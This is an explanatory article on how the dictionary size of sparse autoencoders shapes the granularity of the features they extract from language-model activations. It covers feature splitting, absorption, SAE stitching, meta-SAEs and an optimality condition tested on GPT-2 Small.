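# Is there a correct granularity for decomposing a model's internal representations?

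## Sparse decompositions and the choice of dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for reading a neural network's internal activity. It takes the list of numbers that the network computes partway through its work and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a much longer learned list. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, and has so far been used mainly on language models.

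Anyone training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to choose the dictionary size, the number of features it can learn, in advance. A larger dictionary can add missing features, but it also tends to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones (feature splitting). It can also leave the broad feature inactive on cases that a narrower one now covers (feature absorption). Dictionary size therefore partly determines the granularity of the description, meaning how finely it divides what the network represents. Whether there is a correct granularity depends on what the network contains and on what "correct" means.

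### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes an activation vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. The simplest way to interpret this vector, one number (or "neuron") at a time, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a 512-neuron layer of a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

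The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit, the direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not any tool has found it. According to the hypothesis each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for a given input is roughly the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write this as

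$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is its strength. At the token "Canada", to borrow an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the vector might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A layer can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but it stored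 all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

A reading along one direction also picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference. It causes few errors when features are rare. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, two features, each either 0 or 1, stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The reading is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand.

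Superposition makes granularity a hard problem because it lets a layer of 512 dimensions represent more than 512 features. The size of the layer therefore gives very little guidance on how large the dictionary should be.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

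$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and $\sigma$ is a function that, in the simplest version, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit with an activation (the entry itself) and a direction (the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary size, or width. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because nobody has a list of the network's features to check it against during training.

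What training does check is a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the vector. The term $S$ charges for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

With an L1 penalty, $S$ is the sum of the activations, so a latent's activation goes to zero when it would reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also shrinks the activations that stay nonzero.

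Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI applied the TopK rule to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). The rule drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input. The user can therefore set the number of active latents directly, instead of adjusting $\lambda$ to reach the desired number.

A toy case shows what the decoder does. Take activation vectors of just two numbers, no offset, and a dictionary of three directions of length one: $(1, 0)$ for "country", $(0, 1)$ for "verb" and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "North America". Suppose the vector at "Canada" is $(2.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder gives "country" an activation of 2 and "North America" an activation of 1, the decoder returns

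$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

and two latents have rebuilt the vector exactly. But 2.6 parts "country" and 0.8 parts "verb" would rebuild it exactly too, so the reconstruction error cannot tell the sensible reading from the silly one. The L1 penalty can: the activations add up to 3 in the sensible reading and 3.4 in the silly one.

If we add one dictionary entry that points along the vector, at about $(0.96, 0.29)$, a single "Canada" latent with an activation of 2.72 can reconstruct the vector with a lower loss than either pair. This solution is available only because the dictionary is larger, so the lower loss doesn't settle whether the network represents Canada as one thing or a combination of two.

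### Two settings that nobody knows in advance

The user chooses both the dictionary size and L0, the average number of latents active on one input, and together these set the granularity. Public collections leave both choices open. For the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover Google's Gemma 3 models, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists two widths (about 16,000 and 262,000 latents) and three target L0 ranges (10–20, 30–60 and 60–150), which combine to give six possible descriptions of the same activity.

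Reconstruction error doesn't help much in choosing a dictionary's width, because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304 latents. The error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible vector, so that activating one latent at a time would reconstruct everything perfectly but reveal no structure.

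Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that some values of L0, the number of latents active at once, are more correct than others. Most researchers have treated L0 as a simple trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction quality. To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at once, and trained SAEs with different L0 values on them. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18, it mixed up some of them but still got many right. At 5, every latent included pieces of other features that tended to occur either with the latent's own feature or in its absence.

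Nobody can count the active features in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the right L0 from the average overlap between pairs of decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data. On Gemma-2-2b, with the width held at 32,768 latents, this measure suggested an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The latents also identified human-labelled concepts best at around 200. The estimate is rough because the curve for one layer of Gemma is nearly flat over a wide range, and they trust the measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. It also doesn't determine which width to use.

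A larger dictionary can have a higher share of dead latents and still have more live ones, so the dead share alone may not reveal when a dictionary is too large. A latent is dead if it never activates over a large sample, commonly ten million tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, but the number of live latents rose from about 1 million to nearly 3 million to about 12 million.

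*ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating models, reports the same pattern at a smaller scale. As the dictionary grew 32-fold, the number of latents in use rose from 1,497 to 9,228, but their share of the dictionary fell from 73% to 14%.

Many latents also die because of how the SAE is trained. A latent that never activates gets little or no training signal, so it tends to stay dead. To counter this, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 activations. Since the training method can change the share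 of dead latents this much, a high dead count is weak evidence about how many features the network has.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Someone who asks for the correct granularity may be asking how many parts the network's activity really divides into. There is an answer only if the network has something like what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. A set of units is canonical if it is unique (no different set would serve equally well), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that an idealised set of "true features" exists and that an SAE of unlimited size would return it. An atom is a member of such a fixed set, if there is one. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs of any size find canonical units, and are unsure whether such units exist.

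Part of the trouble is that "feature" has never had a firm definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" is not. Restricting the word to properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has discovered but people have not. They tentatively defined features as properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. This definition also does little to settle the question of granularity, because a large enough network might well dedicate one neuron to dogs and another to labradors.

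"Correct" can also mean best by some stated criterion. In that sense, there is always an answer once someone has chosen the criterion and done the measurements. For example, Templeton and colleagues looked for the number of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computing. This is a sensible way to allocate computing, but the resulting number of latents is not a count of anything in Claude.

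Different criteria can also favor different dictionary sizes. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports results for four dictionary sizes on a model that uses hospital records to predict deaths. Faithfulness, a score for how well the explanation tracks what drives the model's prediction, peaked at 640 latents (0.165, against 0.149 at 1,280). Plausibility, a score for how well the explanation matches what is clinically relevant, peaked at 1,280. The differences are small and come from a single dataset, so the exact sizes deserve little weight.

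Selecting a dictionary by reconstruction error can even mean rejecting the correct one. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where the true features are known, a dictionary made of exactly those features had a reconstruction error of 4.88 when only 5 latents could be active. The SAE that had learned muddled features under the same limit had a lower error, 2.73.

Finally, a dictionary size can be correct for a particular purpose. Leask and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several widths and keep the one that works best for their task. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. It trains a separate SAE at each size and keeps the architecture and sparsity settings the same. That is a reasonable control, but the same settings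 can produce different L0 values. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 series, L0 drifted from 35 to 44 even though the sparsity penalty stayed constant.

A dictionary can be right for a purpose even if canonical units exist and it misses most of them. Bricken and colleagues came close to this conclusion when they conjectured that small dictionaries summarize the true features. If so, they reasoned, finding the "correct number of features" matters less than it might seem. In practice, people choose a size without settling that number. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector and chose 16, because the smallest gave vague latents and the largest gave fragmented and dead ones. *ELROND* settled on a dictionary no larger than the activation vector. These choices don't contradict each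 other, because neither was meant to count a network's features.

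## How the learned features change as the dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues coined the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after training SAEs of several sizes on one layer of a small language model. Their clearest example involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

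Of the three latents, one is active mostly on letters in base64 text and another mostly on digits. The digit latent gives much less support to a digit coming next than the letter latent does, probably because of how the text splits into tokens. Two adjacent digits would normally share a token, so a token with a single digit suggests that the next character is not a digit. The third latent responds to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. It seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responds strongly to a token that encodes six spaces.

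Narrower latents can also affect the output differently from broader ones. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, a latent for "the" in writing about machine learning raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". This is some evidence that the network itself makes the finer distinction.

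Bricken and colleagues traced three latents for technical writing through the larger dictionaries and found that latents merged as well as split, so the latents did not form a simple tree.

### Two readings of splitting

One reading is that the finest latents are the real features. This idea underlies Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the "true features". They suggest that many of these features form clusters with similar directions because they call for similar predictions. For example, several features might respond to full stops in different contexts, and all of them should make a capital letter more likely. A small dictionary has too few latents to separate the features in a cluster, so it represents them all with one direction.

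The other reading is that narrow latents are composites of simpler features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has only six features, three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn those six features, while a larger one could instead learn nine more specific latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". This would lower the sparsity penalty, because each coloured shape would activate one latent instead of two.

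If the finest latents are the real features, adding latents brings the dictionary closer to them, but if narrow latents are composites, adding more can move the dictionary further from the real features.

Both readings predict that split latents will have similar directions, so finding that similarity can't show which reading is right. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, gives an example from GPT-2 Small. A 768-latent SAE has one latent for weekdays, while a 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for individual days. The broad latent's direction is close to the average of the separate ones. The broad latent could be a summary of seven real features, or each of the seven could be "weekday" plus something particular to that day.

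The problem with the conjecture about unlimited dictionaries is that nothing guarantees that splitting stops at the true features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that, with an L1 penalty, a dictionary with one latent per vector, the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described, is among the best possible. For some data, a much smaller dictionary does equally well. In practice, splitting can also continue past the point where the latents have an obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's representation of a position attribute with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents. These were active on small, barely overlapping sets of prompts, and none had an obvious meaning. It would be odd to call those latents the real features and the two-valued attribute a summary of them.

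### Stitching a larger dictionary into a smaller one

Larger dictionaries also contain latents that don't seem to come from splitting. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, found latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller SAE lacked. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell such new latents from finer versions of latents the smaller SAE already had, working mainly with their eight GPT-2 Small SAEs.

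Stitching is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each active latent. A latent from one SAE can therefore be added to another SAE trained at the same place in the network, with the latent's encoder and decoder weights unchanged. Bussmann and Leask added the 1,536 latents of one SAE, one at a time, to the SAE with 768. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, that latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and the output now includes it twice.

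The next step was to find a quick way of predicting which would happen, since testing every combination of latents would take far too long. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles). They called a latent "novel" if its best match was 0.7 or lower, and a "reconstruction" latent if it was higher. Bussmann and Leask report these counts:

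| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents (879) | 281 | 598 |

About 43% of the larger SAE's latents had no close match in the smaller one, and nearly all of those reduced the error. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". On text where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with only 0.29 higher for the larger SAE.

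Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference.

Many of the reconstruction latents duplicate what is already in the small SAE, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in rather than adding them. They linked a latent in the small SAE to a latent in the large SAE whenever the similarity was above the threshold. This produced connected groups, such as one broad latent linked to three narrow ones. In each group, they replaced the small SAE's latents with the large SAE's.

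Most swaps made the reconstruction slightly worse but reduced L0, which fits the idea that much of the benefit of splitting is sparsity. On average, though, the swaps lowered the error, which is possible if a minority of them helped a lot. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by alternating additions and swaps.

Some groups contained a large-SAE latent that was similar to several latents in the small SAE. This looks more like the "blue square" case, because a latent produced only by dividing a broader one should be similar to just one small-SAE latent.

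#### What stitching says about completeness

These results are good evidence that the smaller GPT-2 dictionaries are incomplete. Random variation between training runs can't explain most of the novel latents, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. But stitching can only show that a dictionary is incomplete relative to another one, so it can't establish that a dictionary is complete. Leask and colleagues also did not try it on dictionaries with millions of latents.

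Part of the gain from adding novel latents may also come from having more latents active at once. Bussmann and Leask built "Frankenstein" SAEs by collecting novel latents from SAEs of several sizes and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed activations better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, Frankenstein SAEs are much less sparse. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 (the average number of active latents) of about 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. An ordinary SAE would also reconstruct better with that many active latents.

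A commenter on the post concluded that, at any one width, some features have already split too finely while others are still too rare to have a latent. If that's right, no single width has the right granularity for every feature, and the most useful dictionary might combine latents from several widths.

The exact number of novel latents is less certain than their existence. Bussmann and Leask say they chose the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrarily, and almost a third of the "reconstruction" latents also reduced the error. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the turning point was around 0.4.

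A more basic problem with matching latents by direction is that similar directions don't guarantee similar activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction and never be active on the same input, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. This can happen even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly.

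The disagreement was mild in the GPT-2 dictionaries. For pairs of latents with a direction similarity above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that the two measures tracked each other closely ($R^2 = 0.87$). But splitting is exactly the kind of change that can pull them apart. Suppose that a broad latent divides into several narrow ones that all keep its direction and never overlap. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarity between the broad latent and narrow latent $i$ is then

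$$\rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the broad latent's average squared activation and $m_i$ is the part of it that falls on latent $i$'s inputs. With four equal parts, each narrow latent has a direction similarity of 1 with its parent but an activation similarity of only 0.5. Whether it counts as the same feature depends on which measure one picks.

### Taking latents apart with a meta-SAE

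Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete. To test whether its latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, only on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them on average to reconstruct each direction.

The results are often easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, the last of which is less helpful.

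To check whether such decompositions make sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had it pick the original latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the test was fairly easy, because the four wrong options described random latents. The descriptions "scientist", "German" and "famous" would be enough to pick Einstein over four unrelated topics, even though they are far from a full account of him.

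The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. Many latents in a large dictionary can therefore be approximated by adding up a few latents from a small one.

#### Is 55% enough?

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. This corresponds roughly to a cosine similarity of 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction, only slightly above the 0.7 that counted as a match in the stitching experiments.

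Still, 55% is far more than would be possible if the decoder directions were unrelated, so they clearly have a lot of structure in common. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the closest of 2,304 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the vector's squared length. Four such directions would account for well under a tenth. Training the dictionary would raise this figure, but not to anywhere near 55%.

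Latents can share structure without being made of parts, though. According to Bricken and colleagues, real features have similar directions when they lead to similar predictions, and a meta-SAE could exploit that similarity even if every latent were a genuine unit. The missing 45% might be something specific to Einstein that no combination of "German" and "scientist" captures, or it might be further parts that a meta-SAE with about four active meta-latents could not represent.

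The Einstein latent favours the composite reading in one respect, because it draws on several unrelated clusters of fine features. If small dictionaries only summarised such clusters, we would expect it to belong mainly to one. The meta-SAE results therefore make it hard to treat the latents of a large SAE as independent atoms, but they don't show that the network builds its representation of Einstein from the meta-latents or that the meta-latents are more basic.

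Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tried to make latents harder to decompose. He trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large alongside a meta-SAE with 1,800, and penalised the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. If composite latents are mostly a side effect of ordinary SAE training, this penalty might produce a large improvement.

The improvement was small. The average correlation between latents' activity fell by 7.5%. The score for how well a language model can recognise a latent's real examples from a written description rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Levinson paired each latent with its closest counterpart in an ordinary SAE, the new one scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. With a stronger penalty, error rose by 13% to 20% and the correlations increased instead of falling. Levinson attributes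 this to a strong penalty forcing directions apart even when their similarity reflects something real in the data.

His examples also show that more atomic latents aren't always broader. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalised SAE had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". The penalised SAE also divided "let" into three uses. The Einstein latent was decomposed into broader latents, but these were split into narrower ones, so a search for indivisible units can lead to either, depending on the concept.

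### Absorption and the first-letter test

When splitting only replaces a broad latent with narrower ones, a user can recover the broad concept by finding all of them. Feature absorption makes this harder because the broad latent still looks intact. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered absorption while testing whether SAEs have reliable latents for a word's first letter (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

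The researchers picked this task because the correct answer is always clear. The model, Gemma-2-2B, saw a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then had to give the first letter of a new word. The researchers recorded the activation vector at that word's token. As a baseline, they trained linear probes, which are classifiers that learn a direction for each letter from labelled examples. For each letter, they then chose the SAE latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

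*A is for Absorption* covers more than 200 SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and a range of L0 values. None of them matched the probes. For a "starts with S" latent, precision is the share of the tokens it responds to that start with S, and recall is the share of all S-tokens that it responds to. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall.

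Some of the missing recall came from ordinary splitting. For example, one SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues detected such cases by checking whether a classifier improved markedly when given one more latent. They don't consider this splitting a serious problem, since both latents are easy to find and together cover the concept.

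One 16,000-latent SAE had a good "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. This latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A separate latent for "short" was active instead.

Chanin and colleagues found that this second latent, the "short" latent, carried the information that the word starts with S instead of the main latent. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off changed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. When they first removed the part of its direction along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

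This is a problem for anyone who identifies latents by the examples that activate them most strongly, because those examples would all start with S and would not show that "short" was missing.

#### Why a different size didn't fix it

Chanin and colleagues then measured how often absorption happened. They counted a case when the probe was right, every main latent for the letter was inactive, and one other latent that pointed partly along the probe's direction had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

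The count is probably too low because it misses cases where two latents share the absorbed information or where the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a different token. kubadvorak points out in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* that nearly all the evidence on absorption comes from this one spelling task. The rates might be quite different for concepts unrelated to spelling.

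The trends suggest using a narrower or less sparse SAE, but each has a drawback. A narrower SAE leaves out the novel latents that stitching revealed. In a less sparse SAE, first-letter latents respond to many words that don't start with their letter. No single L0 was best for every letter. Averaged over letters, the best F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, but rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0 available.

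Leask and colleagues found similarly mixed results on other tasks. When they used single latents to predict labels in eight datasets, including the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. In a separate test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

An experiment with artificial data suggests that absorption would persist even in a dictionary of the right size. Chanin and colleagues created four features with directions at right angles and trained an SAE with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made a single change, so that the second feature could occur only when the first did, as "short" can occur only with "starts with S". The first latent stopped activating whenever the second feature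 was present, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. This let the SAE represent both features with one active latent and still reconstruct the vector perfectly.

Setting the SAE's sparsity close to the true value didn't prevent absorption either. In a version with 12 features, of which about 2.1 were active on average, the researchers used a TopK-style SAE limited to an average of 2 active latents. The same absorption occurred between the same parent and child features.

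## Why sparsity training splits features

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in artificial data even when they gave the SAE exactly one latent per feature. This suggests that the training objective causes absorption, because it favors narrow latents whenever they make the description sparser.

The coloured shapes from Leask and colleagues show how large the reward is. The choice there was between six latents with two active and nine combined latents with one active. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles and that each is present with strength 1, so that the vector for a blue square is $(1, 1)$. The two descriptions are

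$$1\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1) = (1, 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{2}\,\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\right) = (1, 1)$$

Both reconstruct the vector exactly, but the activations add up to 2 in the first and about 1.41 in the second, so the L1 penalty is 29% lower with the combined latent. The saving grows with the number of attributes. Four attributes of three values each can be represented by 12 latents with four active, for an L1 penalty of 4, or by 81 latents with one active, for a penalty of 2. A small dictionary can't fit 81 latents, so the combinations appear only as the dictionary grows.

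TopK creates a similar pressure, although it doesn't penalize activations. *C2R* (2026) proves that L1 and TopK both favour splitting and absorption over a clean decomposition that reconstructs equally well. Under TopK, a latent that covers two features at once frees one of the $k$ places, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else. Both rules also apply to each input separately, so neither rewards a latent for covering every case of a concept. *C2R* proposes an extra training term that compares inputs within a batch.

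Combined latents can also take the place of rarer features. Suppose the L1 penalty has strength $\lambda = 0.1$. Giving a latent to a missing feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by about 0.9 each time the feature occurs, because a penalty of 0.1 replaces an error of 1. Giving the latent to "blue square" lowers the loss by only about 0.06 each time a blue square occurs. The combination is still the better use of the latent if it is more than about 15 times as common as the missing feature, and the frequencies of concepts in text vary by much more than a factor of 15.

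Whether a latent counts as a combination depends on the data. If every blue thing in a dataset were square and every square thing were blue, "blue square" would be a single feature, not a combination of two. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that small SAEs had learned combinations of the features built into artificial data. After a reader worked through the mathematics, one of the researchers agreed that the real features of the first dataset were not the ones they had claimed, so the SAE wasn't combining anything.

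### Why "dog" and "labrador" cannot both survive

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out what any optimal dictionary must look like, whatever the data. To do this he leaves out the encoder and lets the activations $z$ take whatever non-negative values give the lowest average of

$$\lVert W z + b - x \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_d z_d$$

The columns of $W$ are the latents' directions, each of length 1, and $b$ is the offset. The factor of 2 is there only to simplify the algebra. At an optimum, no small change to the activations can lower this loss, and this restricts which latents can coexist.

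The restriction involves two quantities. One is the angle $\theta_{dj}$ between the directions of latents $d$ and $j$. The other is $u_j$, the activation of latent $j$ divided by its average over all the data. For a latent that is active at a constant strength on 1% of inputs, $u_j$ is 100 on those inputs and 0 on the rest. At an optimum, every latent $d$ must satisfy

$$(1 - \cos\theta_{d1},\; 1 - \cos\theta_{d2},\; \dots) \in \operatorname{conv}\{(u_1, u_2, \dots) : z_d = 0\}$$

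The right-hand side is the convex hull of the points in the braces, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. Each point gives the activations of the other latents on an input where latent $d$ is off. For a single pair of latents, the convex hull is an interval, so the condition requires $1 - \cos\theta_{dj}$ to lie between the lowest and highest values of $u_j$ on inputs where latent $d$ is off.

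Unrelated sparse features easily meet this condition. While "dog" is off, "Arabic script" can be off or on, so if it occurs on 1% of inputs, its $u$ ranges from 0 to 100. Since $1 - \cos\theta$ is never more than 2, the two directions can be at any angle to each other.

"Labrador" is different because it is never active while "dog" is off. On those inputs its $u$ is always 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. A "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent with different directions therefore can't both be part of an optimal dictionary.

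The change that lowers the loss is easy to follow if the two directions start at right angles. A labrador's vector is $(1, 1)$, and the activations add up to 2. Now tilt the direction of the "labrador" latent towards "dog" by a small angle $\varphi$. The tilted latent supplies part of the "dog" component, so the "dog" latent can be less active, and the total becomes

$$\frac{1}{\cos\varphi} + (1 - \tan\varphi) \approx 2 - \varphi$$

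with $\varphi$ in radians. The reconstruction stays exact throughout. At 10 degrees the total has fallen to 1.84. At 45 degrees it is 1.41, and the "dog" latent is silent. No other input gets worse, because "labrador" is never active without "dog". If it sometimes occurred alone, the tilted latent would add an unwanted bit of "dog" there, and the "dog" latent couldn't cancel this because activations can't be negative.

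The result at 45 degrees is absorption, which is stable. The remaining "dog" latent now means "a dog, but not a labrador", so "labrador" is sometimes active while "dog" is off, and the interval is wide again. Splitting also restores stability, by replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed, no two of which are active together. Dorrell describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

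For categories that never overlap, he gives an exact version of the condition. If category $j$ occurs on a share $q_j$ of inputs, and some inputs belong to no category, the latents are stable when every latent $k$ satisfies

$$\sum_{j \neq k} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1$$

When the directions are at right angles, the left side is the combined share of the other categories, which is always below 1. Even the least favourable geometry is stable if the other categories together cover no more than half of the inputs, and dog breeds in ordinary text cover far less than that.

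A dictionary too small for a "labrador" latent also fails to produce a pure "dog" latent. Dorrell derives a similar condition for the residual, the part of each vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If labradors occur only among dogs and the dictionary has no latent for them, the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the network's "dog" and "labrador" directions are at right angles.

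This kind of training should therefore produce a dictionary without parent and child features whether or not the network represents hierarchies. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

### Testing the condition on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small using text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same collection, roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the totals to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

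Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to data unlike its training data. English Wikipedia produced none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. Activations from some other layers of GPT-2 also produced violations, with 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4, but none at layers 7 and 9.

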